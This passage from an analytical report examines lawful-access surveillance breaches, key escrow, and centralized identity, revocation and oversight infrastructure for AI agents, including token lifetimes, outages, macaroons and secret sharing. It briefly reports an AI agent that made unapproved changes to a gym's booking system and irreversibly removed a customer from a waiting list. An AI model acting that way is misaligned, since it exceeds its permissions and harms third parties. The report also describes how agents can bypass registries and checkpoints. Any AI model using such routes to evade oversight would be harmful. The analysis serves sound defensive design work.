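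In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed software in three of Vodafone's exchanges. It changed 29 blocks of the switches' code, used the switches' built-in wiretapping function to copy calls to the intruders' own phones, and hid itself from the list of running programs. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. Vodafone began to investigate in January 2005 only because some text messages were not arriving. The company removed the software in March, and a Greek regulator later fined it €76 million.

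The Vodafone case supports the warning about a hidden path to people's conversations. The wiretapping function endangered customers even though Vodafone had not bought the management software it would normally need for lawful wiretaps. However, the intruders were skilled enough to rewrite the switches' software and might have found another way to copy calls. The lack of management software also made them harder to catch, so better controls could have reduced the damage.

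A case in Italy supports the warning about insiders. According to Abelson and colleagues, employees of Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, journalists and politicians, between 1996 and 2006. The apparent motive was money, possibly through blackmail.

In 2024 US officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into several American phone companies. SecurityWeek relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the victims included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and that the hackers might have reached the companies' systems for answering wiretap orders. In November the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number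 of people, mostly in government or politics.

The Salt Typhoon hackers took surveillance data, among other material, once they were inside, but this doesn't prove that the wiretapping systems let them in. Phone companies keep many call records for their own purposes, and SecurityWeek reported in December 2024 that officials thought the group wanted much broader access to US networks. CyberScoop (2026) reported that an FBI official still described Salt Typhoon as a broad threat in February 2026.

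That same month, the FBI began investigating a breach of one of its own surveillance systems, which stored the numbers that monitored phones had called or received calls from. The breach probably exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to learn which of its spies the FBI had found. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported that the system also contained personal information about people under investigation. The FBI said the intruder got in through a third party, according to The Hill's *FBI labels data breach ‘major incident,’ notifies Congress* (2026).

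These cases confirm that lawful-access systems attract spies and that insiders can abuse them. Like the thefts from brokers, they are weak evidence of how often this happens, and they provide no test of the predictions about cost and worldwide scale.

### The case for giving authorities access

Denning and Smid argue that court-approved wiretaps have been essential for solving and preventing serious crimes, including terrorism, drug trafficking and public corruption. If criminals can encrypt everything, these wiretaps may yield nothing. They saw Clipper as a compromise that offered strong protection against criminals and foreign spies while giving investigators limited access. They describe many safeguards against abuse but say they did not assess how well these would work.

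The need for key escrow was at first smaller than officials predicted. An FBI unit warned in 1992 that within three years investigators might be able to understand no more than 40% of the calls they tapped. Blaze reports that investigators met encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence they wanted. Many had found ways to get the plaintext from a suspect's computer instead. But encrypted messaging is much more common now, so the 2010 figures are weak evidence about today. They also leave out cases where the police didn't request a wiretap because they expected it to fail.

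Supporters can also point out that key escrow already works inside companies, many of which keep copies of the keys that encrypt staff laptops. If a London bank suspects a trader of fraud, the police can serve a legal notice on the bank's chief executive and open the laptop. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge this example but object to extending escrow to millions of products in countries with different laws. They also note that a suspect may use other encryption software.

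Some key escrow proposals try to limit access. A recovery company could release the key to one conversation instead of a device key that opens them all, though it would then have to handle more requests. Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed in 2018 that police should need physical possession of a locked phone. Police would extract the encrypted passcode from the phone, and the manufacturer would decrypt it after checking the warrant. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently disable it for normal use. Requiring physical possession would make mass surveillance much harder, and owners would usually know that the police had taken their phones. But the manufacturer would still have to guard one or more keys that could help unlock all its phones, while using them to answer thousands of police requests.

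### The dispute since 2015

NIST withdrew the Clipper chip's standard in October 2015, according to its catalog entry for the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). Governments have since focused less on where to store keys and more on whether companies may offer encryption that they themselves can't open.

In early 2025 newspapers reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted cloud backups. Apple stopped offering the strongest encryption for those backups to British users. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users. The original order could have affected people far beyond Britain, which shows why jurisdiction matters.

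US agencies have had to promote encryption while defending their access to encrypted data. In December 2024, when Salt Typhoon was still inside phone networks, a CISA official advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that a company can open when a court orders it to. The 2026 breach of the FBI's own system makes it harder to argue that authorities can protect the data they obtain, though the data is no less useful to investigators.

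### How a broker differs from an escrow agent

A permission broker has the same weakness as an escrow agent. Both hold access that others want, and secure storage doesn't protect that access while it is being used. Clipper's key components were combined in a decryption machine, and the intruder at Composio got into the environment where the company decrypted tokens.

But Abelson and colleagues compared escrow with the same encryption without escrow. Ana could make encrypted calls without an escrow agent, and they would be safer. A broker serves Ana herself, and without it she would have to keep the tokens somewhere else, such as on her laptop. The report's conclusion that escrow is "inherently less secure" therefore doesn't directly apply to brokers.

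Revocation also limits some of the harm. Ana's mail provider can cancel a stolen token, but once someone has recorded an encrypted call and stolen its key, nobody can make the call secret again. A preference store is closer to key escrow, since the facts it exposes can't be cancelled the way a token can.

A broker can also notify Ana whenever it uses her access. Escrow for the police has to be secret to be useful, so it can't offer this protection. Giving authorities secret access to the broker would remove the protection too, even if the broker had been safe without it.

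Like a certificate authority, an identity registry can work without storing its users' secrets. Abelson and colleagues distinguish certification from key recovery for this reason. Nobody should escrow the private key of Ana's agent, since anyone with a copy could sign purchases in the agent's name. An authority that only wants to stop a misbehaving agent can ask for revocation, which doesn't require stored secrets.

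### When the law compels an operator

A court could order even a broker with no built-in police access to hand over records of what Ana's agent did, and logs like Composio's may include the contents of her mail. Depending on local law, a single order could reveal information from all twenty of her accounts. If investigators instead went to her mail provider, bank and airline separately, each would check the request and might object.

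The case of Lavabit, a small American email provider, shows how an investigation of one customer can put all the others at risk. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about the account of Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked secret documents. A federal court ordered Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected connections to all of the service's roughly 400,000 accounts. Levison first supplied them as 11 pages of almost unreadable print. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he delivered a usable copy, which he did two days later. He then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 without deciding whether the government had the right to demand the keys, because Levison had not raised his main arguments in time.

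The court's order limited how the FBI could use the keys, but nothing in the keys themselves enforced those limits. A broker can reduce this danger by encrypting each customer's tokens separately, so it can comply with an order about Ana without exposing other customers. If Ana's startup holds the encryption key, investigators would also have to approach the startup. But a government may demand that a company change such a design, as the British order to Apple shows.

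An authority could also order an intermediary to cut Ana off, for example by removing her agent from the main identity registry. She would notice this sooner than secret access to her records, but she might not know who ordered it or where to appeal. The order could come from a country she has never visited if the registry's operator is based there.

A large operator may be better able to resist a bad order because it can afford lawyers and has a reputation to protect, whereas Levison initially had to represent himself in court. But one order to a large operator can also reach more people, and the operator may have a valuable government contract to lose. Ana's records are safest if the operator never keeps them, since a court can't make it hand over a copy of her doctor's letter that it doesn't have.

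## Oversight from a central point: monitoring, revocation and outages

A court that orders a broker to hand over Ana's records is taking advantage of the broker's central position. People whose job is to keep agents in check, such as a company's security team or a financial regulator, may want to use that position too, though mainly to stop harmful agents. Their case for centralization has four premises:

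1. Overseers must be able to see what agents do, attribute it to someone and stop it.
2. This requires a point that agents' actions pass through.
3. One operator must run that point.
4. The benefit is greater than the added risk.

The claim that agents need a checkpoint does not imply that a single company should run it, so each claim needs its own support.

### Seeing, attributing and stopping

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI agent that had tampered with a gym's booking system. The agent's user wanted to reserve classes, and the agent made changes nobody had approved so that it could book them outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. That customer would want to know which agent did it, who was responsible for the agent,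 and how to stop it from happening again.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, a unique identifier linked to information such as past incidents and the company running the system. In one hypothetical case, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Any forum can cancel the agent's token, but the agent can move on to the next forum. If it presents the same ID everywhere, the company running it receives several complaints about one instance and can shut that instance down.

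In another case, an agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents that run on several companies' systems. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow links between the IDs to the original agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police could perhaps have traced the calls through internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

An intermediary could hold Ana's name and release it only to authorized parties, so that her agent's ID doesn't reveal it to everyone who sees it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this to license plates, which link a car to a driver through a registry. But the intermediary would then have a record of whose agent did what, which a thief could steal or a government could demand.

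Recording actions is also easier than understanding them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed official advice on this. The directorate released it on May 1 with CISA (2026) and agencies from Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that the logs are often too long and repetitive to be useful. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every request.

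The information attached to an ID may also be wrong. In their paper on infrastructure, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One researcher found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. An overseer who relied on similar certificates for agents could end up watching the wrong agents.

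These objections weaken the claim that a central record would let overseers judge agents well. They weaken the claim that overseers need a way to stop agents less, because the gym can block an agent without knowing why that agent removed a customer from the waiting list.

### A point that actions pass through

In their guidance, the agencies tell organizations to keep a trusted registry of their agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. They also apply the principle of complete mediation to agents by telling organizations to verify each request at a "centralised policy decision point", a system that decides whether a particular agent may perform a particular action.

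Another scenario in the guidance shows why the check should happen every time. A customer-support agent receives broad permissions at startup and keeps relying on them. An attacker takes over its scheduling software and uses the old approval to reach account-management functions that should require a new check, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

South recommends that tools leave authorization to a dedicated server, so that an administrator can set policy in one place. This works best inside a single organization, where everyone already accepts the same administrator.

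NIST is considering how to put such arrangements into practice. Its February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to link an agent's actions to a human's approval, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and revoke agents' keys. The standards under consideration include OAuth and SCIM, a protocol for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. The draft contains questions and proposals, not instructions that a company could follow. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that it drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST plans a demonstration project.

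The most serious difficulty is that some agents never reach the checkpoint. Ana could run an open model on her laptop and let it control her browser, where she is already logged in to her mail and bank. Because the agent would click the same buttons she does, it would need no token from a broker and no entry in a registry. Ana would have little reason to register it, and a criminal would have even less. South warns that agents operating a screen in this way bypass the authorization controls built for software.

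In their infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues consider giving agents a separate entrance to each service, called an agent channel. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the agent channel while people kept using the human entrance. However, they note that a monitor on the agent channel would miss any agent that used the human entrance.

The relying service is more likely than a broker or registry to notice these agents, because every request must eventually reach the service. It can require credentials from an agent regardless of where the agent runs. South and colleagues want their delegation tokens to work for local agents as well as those run by AI companies, since both can cause harm. Chan and colleagues' paper on IDs suggests requiring identification for the most consequential actions, such as large payments and phone calls to people. For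 other actions, services could limit the number of requests from unidentified software without blocking it entirely.

To apply a rule only to agents, however, a service has to distinguish them from people, and CAPTCHAs and similar tests are unreliable. A bank could avoid this problem by requiring Ana to confirm every large transfer on her phone, whether she or an agent appears to be making it. That would protect her money without a registry, but it wouldn't give an overseer a list of agents.

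A strict ID requirement could also shut out people who run their own agents or force them to use a large company's. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service for issuing IDs, modeled on Let's Encrypt. This would keep access open, but a free ID that software can obtain in seconds gives little evidence of who is responsible for the agent.

Booth and colleagues' initial project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources and concentrates on companies' internal systems. This is a sensible starting point, because a company can block unregistered software on its own network. But it means the official work is furthest along where a checkpoint is easiest to enforce. On the open web, a central registry can cover only the agents whose operators cooperate and those that relying services manage to force to register.

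### One operator or many

An operator that serves many companies can see patterns that no single company can. For example, a bank may notice one odd transfer and an airline one odd booking, while a broker connected to both can see that the same agent made them a minute apart. The broker may also be able to cut that agent off from all the companies it serves at once, much as Composio revoked most of its users' tokens after its breach.

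This is a good reason to have some broad view of agents' activity, but the Five Eyes guidance is written for individual organizations and doesn't support a single operator for everyone. If ten thousand companies followed it, each would have its own policy decision point, which could stop agents only in that company's systems. The guidance also advises each organization to avoid relying on a single security mechanism and to use several independent monitoring systems that check one another.

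The forums in Chan and colleagues' example don't need a common operator either. They need to recognize the same ID and know whom to contact about it. If a hundred registries used compatible IDs and shared warnings promptly, overseers could get much of the benefit of a single registry. A single database would still avoid the delay between one registry's warning and another's response, which an agent might exploit. But even a single registry can't stop an agent until the services that rely on the registry learn of its decision.

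### How services learn that a credential is no longer valid

Suppose a thief copies the token that Ana's agent uses at the airline, and the token's issuer cancels it at 10:05. The airline will keep accepting the token until it learns of the cancellation. It can learn in several ways.

With an online check, the airline sends the token to the issuer whenever someone presents it. The issuer replies that the token is active or inactive and may add what it permits. In OAuth this is called token introspection. Browsers have used a similar protocol, OCSP, to check website certificates. Revocation can take effect on the next request, but the issuer learns about each use and has to be available all the time. The check also takes time. ImperialViolet (2012), the blog of Google engineer Adam Langley, put the median successful OCSP check at about 300 milliseconds and the average at nearly a second. Reusing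 saved answers is faster but delays revocation, and OCSP answers typically stayed valid for a few days.

With a revocation list, the issuer instead publishes a signed list of cancelled credentials, and the airline downloads it and looks up each token in its own copy. The issuer no longer sees every use, but the airline's copy may be out of date.

Long revocation lists are also awkward to distribute. Google therefore compiled a shorter one for Chrome and sent it to users' browsers at least once a day, according to Packet Storm's *Chrome Has A Different Take On Certificate Revocation*. Google had hoped that certificate authorities would separate urgent revocations, such as those after a theft, from routine ones, so it could send only the urgent ones. ImperialViolet (2014) reported that they mostly hadn't done this. Agent registries could avoid the problem by recording the reason for each revocation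 from the start.

With a short-lived token, the airline checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time itself, without asking the issuer or consulting a revocation list. This is called offline checking. To revoke the agent's access, the issuer refuses to renew the token, but the current one works until it expires.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard that lets one company warn others as soon as something changes. The airline subscribes to signed notices from the issuer, which might report that a session has ended or that a credential may have been stolen. When one arrives, the airline can end the agent's session even if its token has hours left. The airline can also send notices, so it could report its suspicions to Ana's login provider before the thief tries her bank. This resembles what a central operator offers, without giving one company control of every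 account. But a service that hasn't subscribed won't receive the warnings, and a false warning can lock Ana's agent out of many services at once.

| Method | When revocation takes effect | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Online check | At the next request, unless the service saved an earlier answer | The service must accept or refuse without an answer |
| Revocation list | When the service downloads a new list | The service can use its old list for a while |
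| Short-lived token | When the token expires | The agent can work until the token expires |
| Shared signal | When the service receives and acts on the warning | No warnings arrive, but existing tokens still work |

Services can combine these methods. An airline might check tokens offline when an agent looks up a departure time, ask the issuer before it accepts a payment, and listen for warnings in between.

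### How long a token should last

Offline checking creates a direct tradeoff between theft and outages. Suppose the issuer creates a token at time s with a life of T. If a thief copies it at time t, before it expires, he can use it for

```
time left = s + T − t
```

This is at most T. If the issuer goes down at time t instead, the same formula gives the time the agent can keep working. Shortening T therefore cuts equally the maximum time that a thief can use the token and that an honest agent can work through an outage.

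If tokens last ten minutes, a thief who copies one can use it for at most ten minutes, and for five on average if the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life. But if the issuer is down for three hours, every agent stops within ten minutes and stays stopped for at least two hours and 50 minutes. If tokens last a day, the thief has up to 24 hours, but the same outage stops only the agents whose tokens expire during it, which is one in eight if expiry times are spread evenly across the day.

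| | Ten-minute tokens | One-day tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Longest a stolen token works | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Longest an agent survives an outage | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Agents that a three-hour outage stops | All | 1 in 8 |
| Average working time lost per agent in that outage | 2 hours 55 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Renewals for a million agents | About 1,670 a second | About 12 a second |

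These figures assume that agents renew each token when it expires. An agent that renews halfway through each token's lifetime always has at least half of T left, so with one-day tokens it can keep working through any outage of up to 12 hours. But a thief who copies its newest token can also use it for at least 12 hours.

Ten minutes can still be long enough for serious harm. The intruder who copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 2025 needed just over three minutes. A shorter-lived token would barely have helped, but a narrower scope or a limit on how much data one token can copy might have. The difference between a token that lasts ten minutes and one that lasts a day matters much more for an attack that takes days, such as watching Ana's mail for a password reset.

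The right value of T therefore depends on what the token permits. A one-day token may be fine for reading flight times, but one that permits transfers of €10,000 should expire within minutes or require an online check. The Five Eyes guidance similarly recommends credentials that expire when a job ends and fresh proof of identity before every privileged action.

### When the thief controls the issuer

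A short token life limits the damage from theft only if the thief can't get another token. A thief with a copied refresh token can keep renewing until someone revokes it. A thief with the issuer's signing key can sign new tokens himself, with any expiry time he chooses. The airline could refuse tokens that expire more than ten minutes ahead, but he could sign a new one every ten minutes.

The hackers who forged Microsoft's sign-in tokens in 2023 could reach some mailboxes for at least six weeks. If each token had expired after ten minutes, they would have needed 6,048 tokens to cover six weeks, which a program could easily produce.

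If a thief steals only the issuer's key, an online check can catch forged tokens, provided the issuer rejects any token it has no record of creating. If the thief also controls the server that answers these checks, he can confirm his own tokens and suppress warnings about them. The services that rely on the issuer then have to stop trusting its key, as browsers did with DigiNotar's. Even if tokens expire quickly, the harm lasts until someone discovers the forgery and every service stops trusting the key. This also cuts off all the honest agents that depend on that key.

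### The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025

A central checkpoint can also fail without an attack and block everyone who depends on it. On June 12, 2025, a failure in a system called Service Control disrupted much of Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies. Service Control helps check whether each request from outside software is authorized, follows policy and stays within the customer's quota. Ventrata, an affected customer, reposted Google's explanation of the failure as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

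Google ran a separate copy of Service Control in each region, with its own database. This protected the system against a fire or a broken machine, but Google copied policy changes to all the databases almost instantly. On May 29 it had added a feature for extra quota checks, introducing the code one region at a time. This should have revealed any flaw before it spread, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout.

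At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the system and spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blank fields, so it crashed in every region, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, had found the cause within ten, and finished switching off the faulty check in about 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In a large region in the central United States, so many copies restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. A preliminary Google report, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), put the whole incident at three hours. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists 7 hours and 27 minutes before full resolution.

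The outage affected Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, as well as other companies such as Spotify, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. GitLab, which hosts software projects, recorded almost three hours of failures in its *Incident Review* (2025). Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists the company's identity checks among the affected services. Because of one policy update, Ana's agent could have lost access to her mail, her calendar and a way to prove who she was.

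Programs that were already running were often less affected. BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that the failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. Software that needed a new decision from the central system was more vulnerable. Similarly, an agent can keep working during an outage until its token expires.

The outage also affected Cloudflare Access, which controls who may log in to companies' internal applications. Every login that depended on a user's identity failed (Cloudflare, 2025). Access kept its policies and identity information in a Cloudflare storage service that relied on an outside cloud provider. According to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), the company had moved that service to a single provider earlier in the year to simplify it, knowing that this increased the risk.

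For an overseer, the loss of information was as worrying as the lockout. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. At Cloudflare, some administrators' sessions that were already open failed to save their command logs. A central system that both controls and records agents could fail in the same way, so that agents with valid tokens keep working while nobody can see what they do.

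Central operation helped with the repair, since Google could find the fault once and fix it for everyone. Google had rolled out the code carefully, region by region, but this didn't prevent a global failure because the policy data spread by a faster route. Google promised to spread such data gradually. An agent registry would face a harder choice, because overseers want an update that removes a dangerous agent to take effect everywhere within seconds.

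### Failing open and failing closed

When a service can't get an answer from its checkpoint, it either lets the request through (fails open) or refuses it (fails closed).

Cloudflare designed Access to fail closed, so the outage locked out employees but did not let strangers in. Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that it could still serve requests when one of its checks broke. Both choices are defensible, because a quota check that fails open for three hours may let some customers use more than their share, while a login check that fails open could give an intruder a company's private files. However, Service Control also checks authorization, and failing open on those checks would be much more dangerous than on quota checks.

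Browsers faced this choice whenever an online check of a website's certificate got no answer. They could reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail). ImperialViolet (2014) reported that everyone used soft-fail, partly to avoid creating a single point of failure. ImperialViolet (2011) had pointed out that under hard-fail, an outage at one certificate authority could take down huge parts of the web.

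Soft-fail kept websites working but made the check almost useless against the attackers it was meant to stop. Someone who controls the hotel's wifi and wants to impersonate Ana's airline can also block her browser's request to check the certificate. The browser gets no response and accepts the fake site. Langley's 2012 post compared the soft-fail check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because it works 99% of the time but fails when the driver needs it. The check could help against an attacker close to the website's server, who can't block every visitor's request. But Langley thought such an attacker could get new certificates from other authorities.

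The problem is less serious for agents, because the airline would normally ask the issuer about a token over its own connection, which a thief who copied the token from Ana's laptop probably can't block. He could still flood the issuer with traffic until it stopped answering, or wait for an outage. If the airline fails open, his stolen token then works even after the issuer has cancelled it. If every service fails closed, an attacker can disrupt agents everywhere by knocking out the issuer. Services that fail open during an outage may also never receive an overseer's order to stop an agent.

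Most services can set different rules for different actions. While the issuer is down, the airline could let Ana's agent look up her booking but refuse to sell it a new ticket. The Five Eyes guidance similarly recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but that systems keep some functions working when others fail. If the airline cancels Ana's flight home during the outage, she should be able to rebook it herself, using a login that doesn't depend on the same issuer.

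### Is the benefit worth the risk?

So far, the benefits of central oversight rest more on argument than on measurement. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity and accountability systems for agents as being at an early stage and said it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. Chan and colleagues and the Five Eyes guidance use hypothetical cases to explain how a registry or central log could help, but neither counts the harmful agents caught or the honest ones stopped by mistake.

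The best practical evidence comes from stolen tokens. Revoking the Drift tokens ended the thefts from Salesforce in August 2025, which was a success for central control. But Salesloft's central store had also made the mass theft possible, so any assessment that credits centralization with stopping the thefts should also count the harm they caused. The State Department's discovery of the forged Microsoft tokens supports giving customers their own logs, so that they can notice what the central operator missed.

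A useful trial would compare similar groups of services with and without a shared registry. It would record who noticed each harmful action first, how long the agent kept working afterward, how many honest agents lost access, and how many hours of outage occurred. Without such figures, a regulator can't tell whether stopping a harmful agent ten minutes sooner is worth an outage that stops a million agents for three hours.

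The case for a central checkpoint is already fairly strong within a single company. The company is responsible for its agents, can keep unregistered ones off its network, and suffers most of the harm if the checkpoint fails. It can already close an employee's account, and it needs to be able to do the same to a software agent's.

For the public as a whole, the benefits of a checkpoint do not by themselves justify a single operator, because relying services can demand identification for dangerous actions and share warnings about particular agents without all depending on one company. A single operator might stop some agents faster, but it would also have more power to exclude agents, be a more useful target for a court order, and be able to halt far more activity through one mistake. Those drawbacks could be acceptable for a narrow class of actions, such as very large payments, where minutes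 matter and an agent can do lasting harm, but not for actions like checking the departure time of Ana's flight.

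## Designs that divide or limit an intermediary's power

An overseer who needs to stop Ana's agent doesn't need the power to act as that agent. A permission broker usually has both powers, because it stores tokens that work for whoever presents them. Several designs separate the two powers or limit what a thief or dishonest operator can do with them. Companies already use some of these designs, but most versions made for AI agents are prototypes or draft standards from 2026.

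### Tokens that need a key

An issuer can make a copied token useless by binding it to the agent's key. It writes a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token before signing it. With every request, the agent also signs a statement of what it is asking for and when. The airline refuses the request unless the signature matches the fingerprint. OAuth has had a standard method for this, called DPoP, since 2023.

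A thief who finds such a token in a log or a support ticket can't use it without the private key. But binding helps little if a broker keeps the token and the key in the same place, because an intruder who can run code there can sign requests too. Ana could instead keep the key in her laptop's security chip, which signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder on the laptop could still get signatures from the chip, much as DigiNotar's intruder did from its hardware module, but only until she locked him out. But her agent's overnight fare checks would stop whenever the laptop was off.

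Key-bound tokens protect Ana only at services that support them. She still has to trust the issuer, which could bind a new token to a swindler's key.

### Narrowing a permission as it passes to another agent

Ana's travel agent may hand the purchase to a second agent that specializes in booking. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that under OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token's scope. The travel agent must therefore either contact the server before each hand-off or pass on more authority than the second agent needs.

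*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions its holder can narrow but not widen. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key with a message to produce a short value from which nobody can practically recover the key.

Suppose the company that stores Ana's card has a secret root key, K. It gives her travel agent a macaroon that permits use of the card, along with this value:

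```
s0 = HMAC(K, "permit 4821: use Ana's card")
```

Before passing the macaroon on, the travel agent adds three restrictions, called caveats. Each value serves as the key for the next:

```
s1 = HMAC(s0, "airline = Example Air")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 400 EUR")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-12-12 00:00")
```

The second agent receives the four lines of text and s3, but not the earlier values. When it tries to pay, the card company recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s3 and checks the request against every caveat. It refuses a payment for a €580 ticket, to a different airline or after Friday. To remove the Friday deadline, the second agent would need s2, which it can't compute from s3. It could add "amount <= 4,000 EUR", but the card company would enforce both limits, so the maximum would still be €400.

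Caveats apply to each request separately. The second agent could therefore buy ten €400 tickets before Friday unless the card company also keeps count.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as a revocation service's statement that the permission is still valid. That service could block Ana's purchase by withholding the proof, but it couldn't make a purchase itself.

The main drawback of macaroons is that anyone who checks one needs the secret key. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) notes that the same key mints new tokens. This is fine if only one card company checks them, but if 100 airlines shared the key, each could forge permissions for the others. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes public-key signatures instead, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token but not forge one.

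In a mailing-list review of that draft, Neil (2026) objected that the broader parent tokens remain valid and apparently aren't bound to a key. An agent that received the whole chain might reuse a parent token. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by binding each token to its holder's key. The travel agent uses its key to sign a narrower token for the second agent, without contacting the server.

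### Macaroons in use

Fly.io, a cloud company that calls itself the internet's largest user of macaroons, had used them for a couple of years when it published *Operationalizing Macaroons*. It keeps the root keys in a small database on isolated machines in three regions, and only a handful of its thousands of machines can create new tokens. More than 98% of checks use a saved result and never reach the database. Machines use a revocation feed to identify which saved results to discard, and a machine that loses contact for too long discards them all.

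Fly.io reports that no incident has required intervention in its token system for over a year. This is good evidence that macaroons can work reliably, but Fly.io still controls every root key, and its customers rarely narrow their own tokens, though they can.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) automates the first narrowing of the agent's permissions. Its prototype compares a user's request with descriptions of the available permissions and puts only the most relevant ones in the macaroon. In tests with more than 3,100 possible operations, the prototype removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions and, about 91% of the time, included every permission the agent needed. In most other cases, the agent would have had only some of the permissions it needed.

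The prototype also narrowed a token about 30 times faster than OAuth's token exchange did, but users would hardly notice the difference because a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average, about ten of which went to the language model. CAPMAS removes the central server from hand-offs between agents, but the server still approves every final action and can revoke a macaroon immediately. A server outage would therefore stop all the agents from using services.

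### Encryption keys held by the customer

Many services still issue bearer tokens, which a broker has to store. The broker can encrypt them with a key that the customer controls, an option that Composio promised during its breach. For each call, the customer's key service decrypts one token for the broker, which can't read the others.

The customer is the startup that built Ana's agent, so Ana has to trust it with the key. Because the agent works overnight, the key service also has to answer requests without human approval. An intruder in the broker's execution environment might be able to request tokens in the same way. But the startup could limit the number of requests and see them in its own log, instead of relying on the broker to notice the theft. If the startup stops answering requests, the intruder can't unlock more tokens but keeps any already copied.

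If the key were lost, a broker's users would only have to reconnect their accounts. The loss would be worse with a preference store, because Ana might lose years of information that no other company has.

### Sharing a secret with a straight line

To avoid depending on one key holder, Ana could split a key among her phone, her broker and a recovery company so that any two of them together can use it. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. The simplest case uses a straight line, which takes two points to determine.

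The arithmetic takes place in a small prime field, here the whole numbers from 0 to 16. After each calculation, Ana's software keeps only the remainder from dividing by 17. Suppose the secret is 12. The software picks a random slope, 10, and calculates three points on the line y = 12 + 10x:

```
Phone              x = 1    12 + 10 = 22    share  5
Broker             x = 2    12 + 20 = 32    share 15
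Recovery company   x = 3    12 + 30 = 42    share  8
```

It then deletes the secret and the slope. If the broker goes down, the phone and the recovery company can recover the secret:

```
slope  = (8 − 5) / (3 − 1) = 3 / 2 = 3 × 9 = 27, remainder 10
secret = 5 − 10 = −5, which equals 12 in this field
```

Dividing by 2 here means multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. On its own, the broker knows only that the line passes through (2, 15). For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope would produce that share, so the broker learns nothing about the secret. Real systems use primes with nearly 80 digits.

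### Signing without putting the key together

Recovering the secret puts the whole key on one machine, which was also a weakness of Clipper's decryption machines. Threshold signing avoids this. In one common kind of digital signature, called a Schnorr signature, the signer multiplies the private key by a number calculated partly from the message. Suppose that number is 3. The correct product is 3 × 12 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 2. The phone and the recovery company can get the same result from their shares:

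```
Phone              3 × 10 × 5 = 150    remainder 14
Recovery company   3 ×  8 × 8 = 192    remainder  5
Total              14 + 5     =  19    remainder  2
```

The multipliers 10 and 8 depend only on which two parties take part. In a real signature, each party also adds its part of a one-time random number, because otherwise anyone who saw a party's contribution could work out that party's share.

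This suits a registry's signing key or the private key behind a key-bound token. It doesn't suit an ordinary refresh token, because some machine has to assemble the whole token to send it to the mail provider.

At least two parties have to be online for every signature and, unlike Clipper's two escrow agencies, check requests independently. Ana still has to trust the software that created and split the key, unless the parties create their shares jointly.

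### A log of delegations

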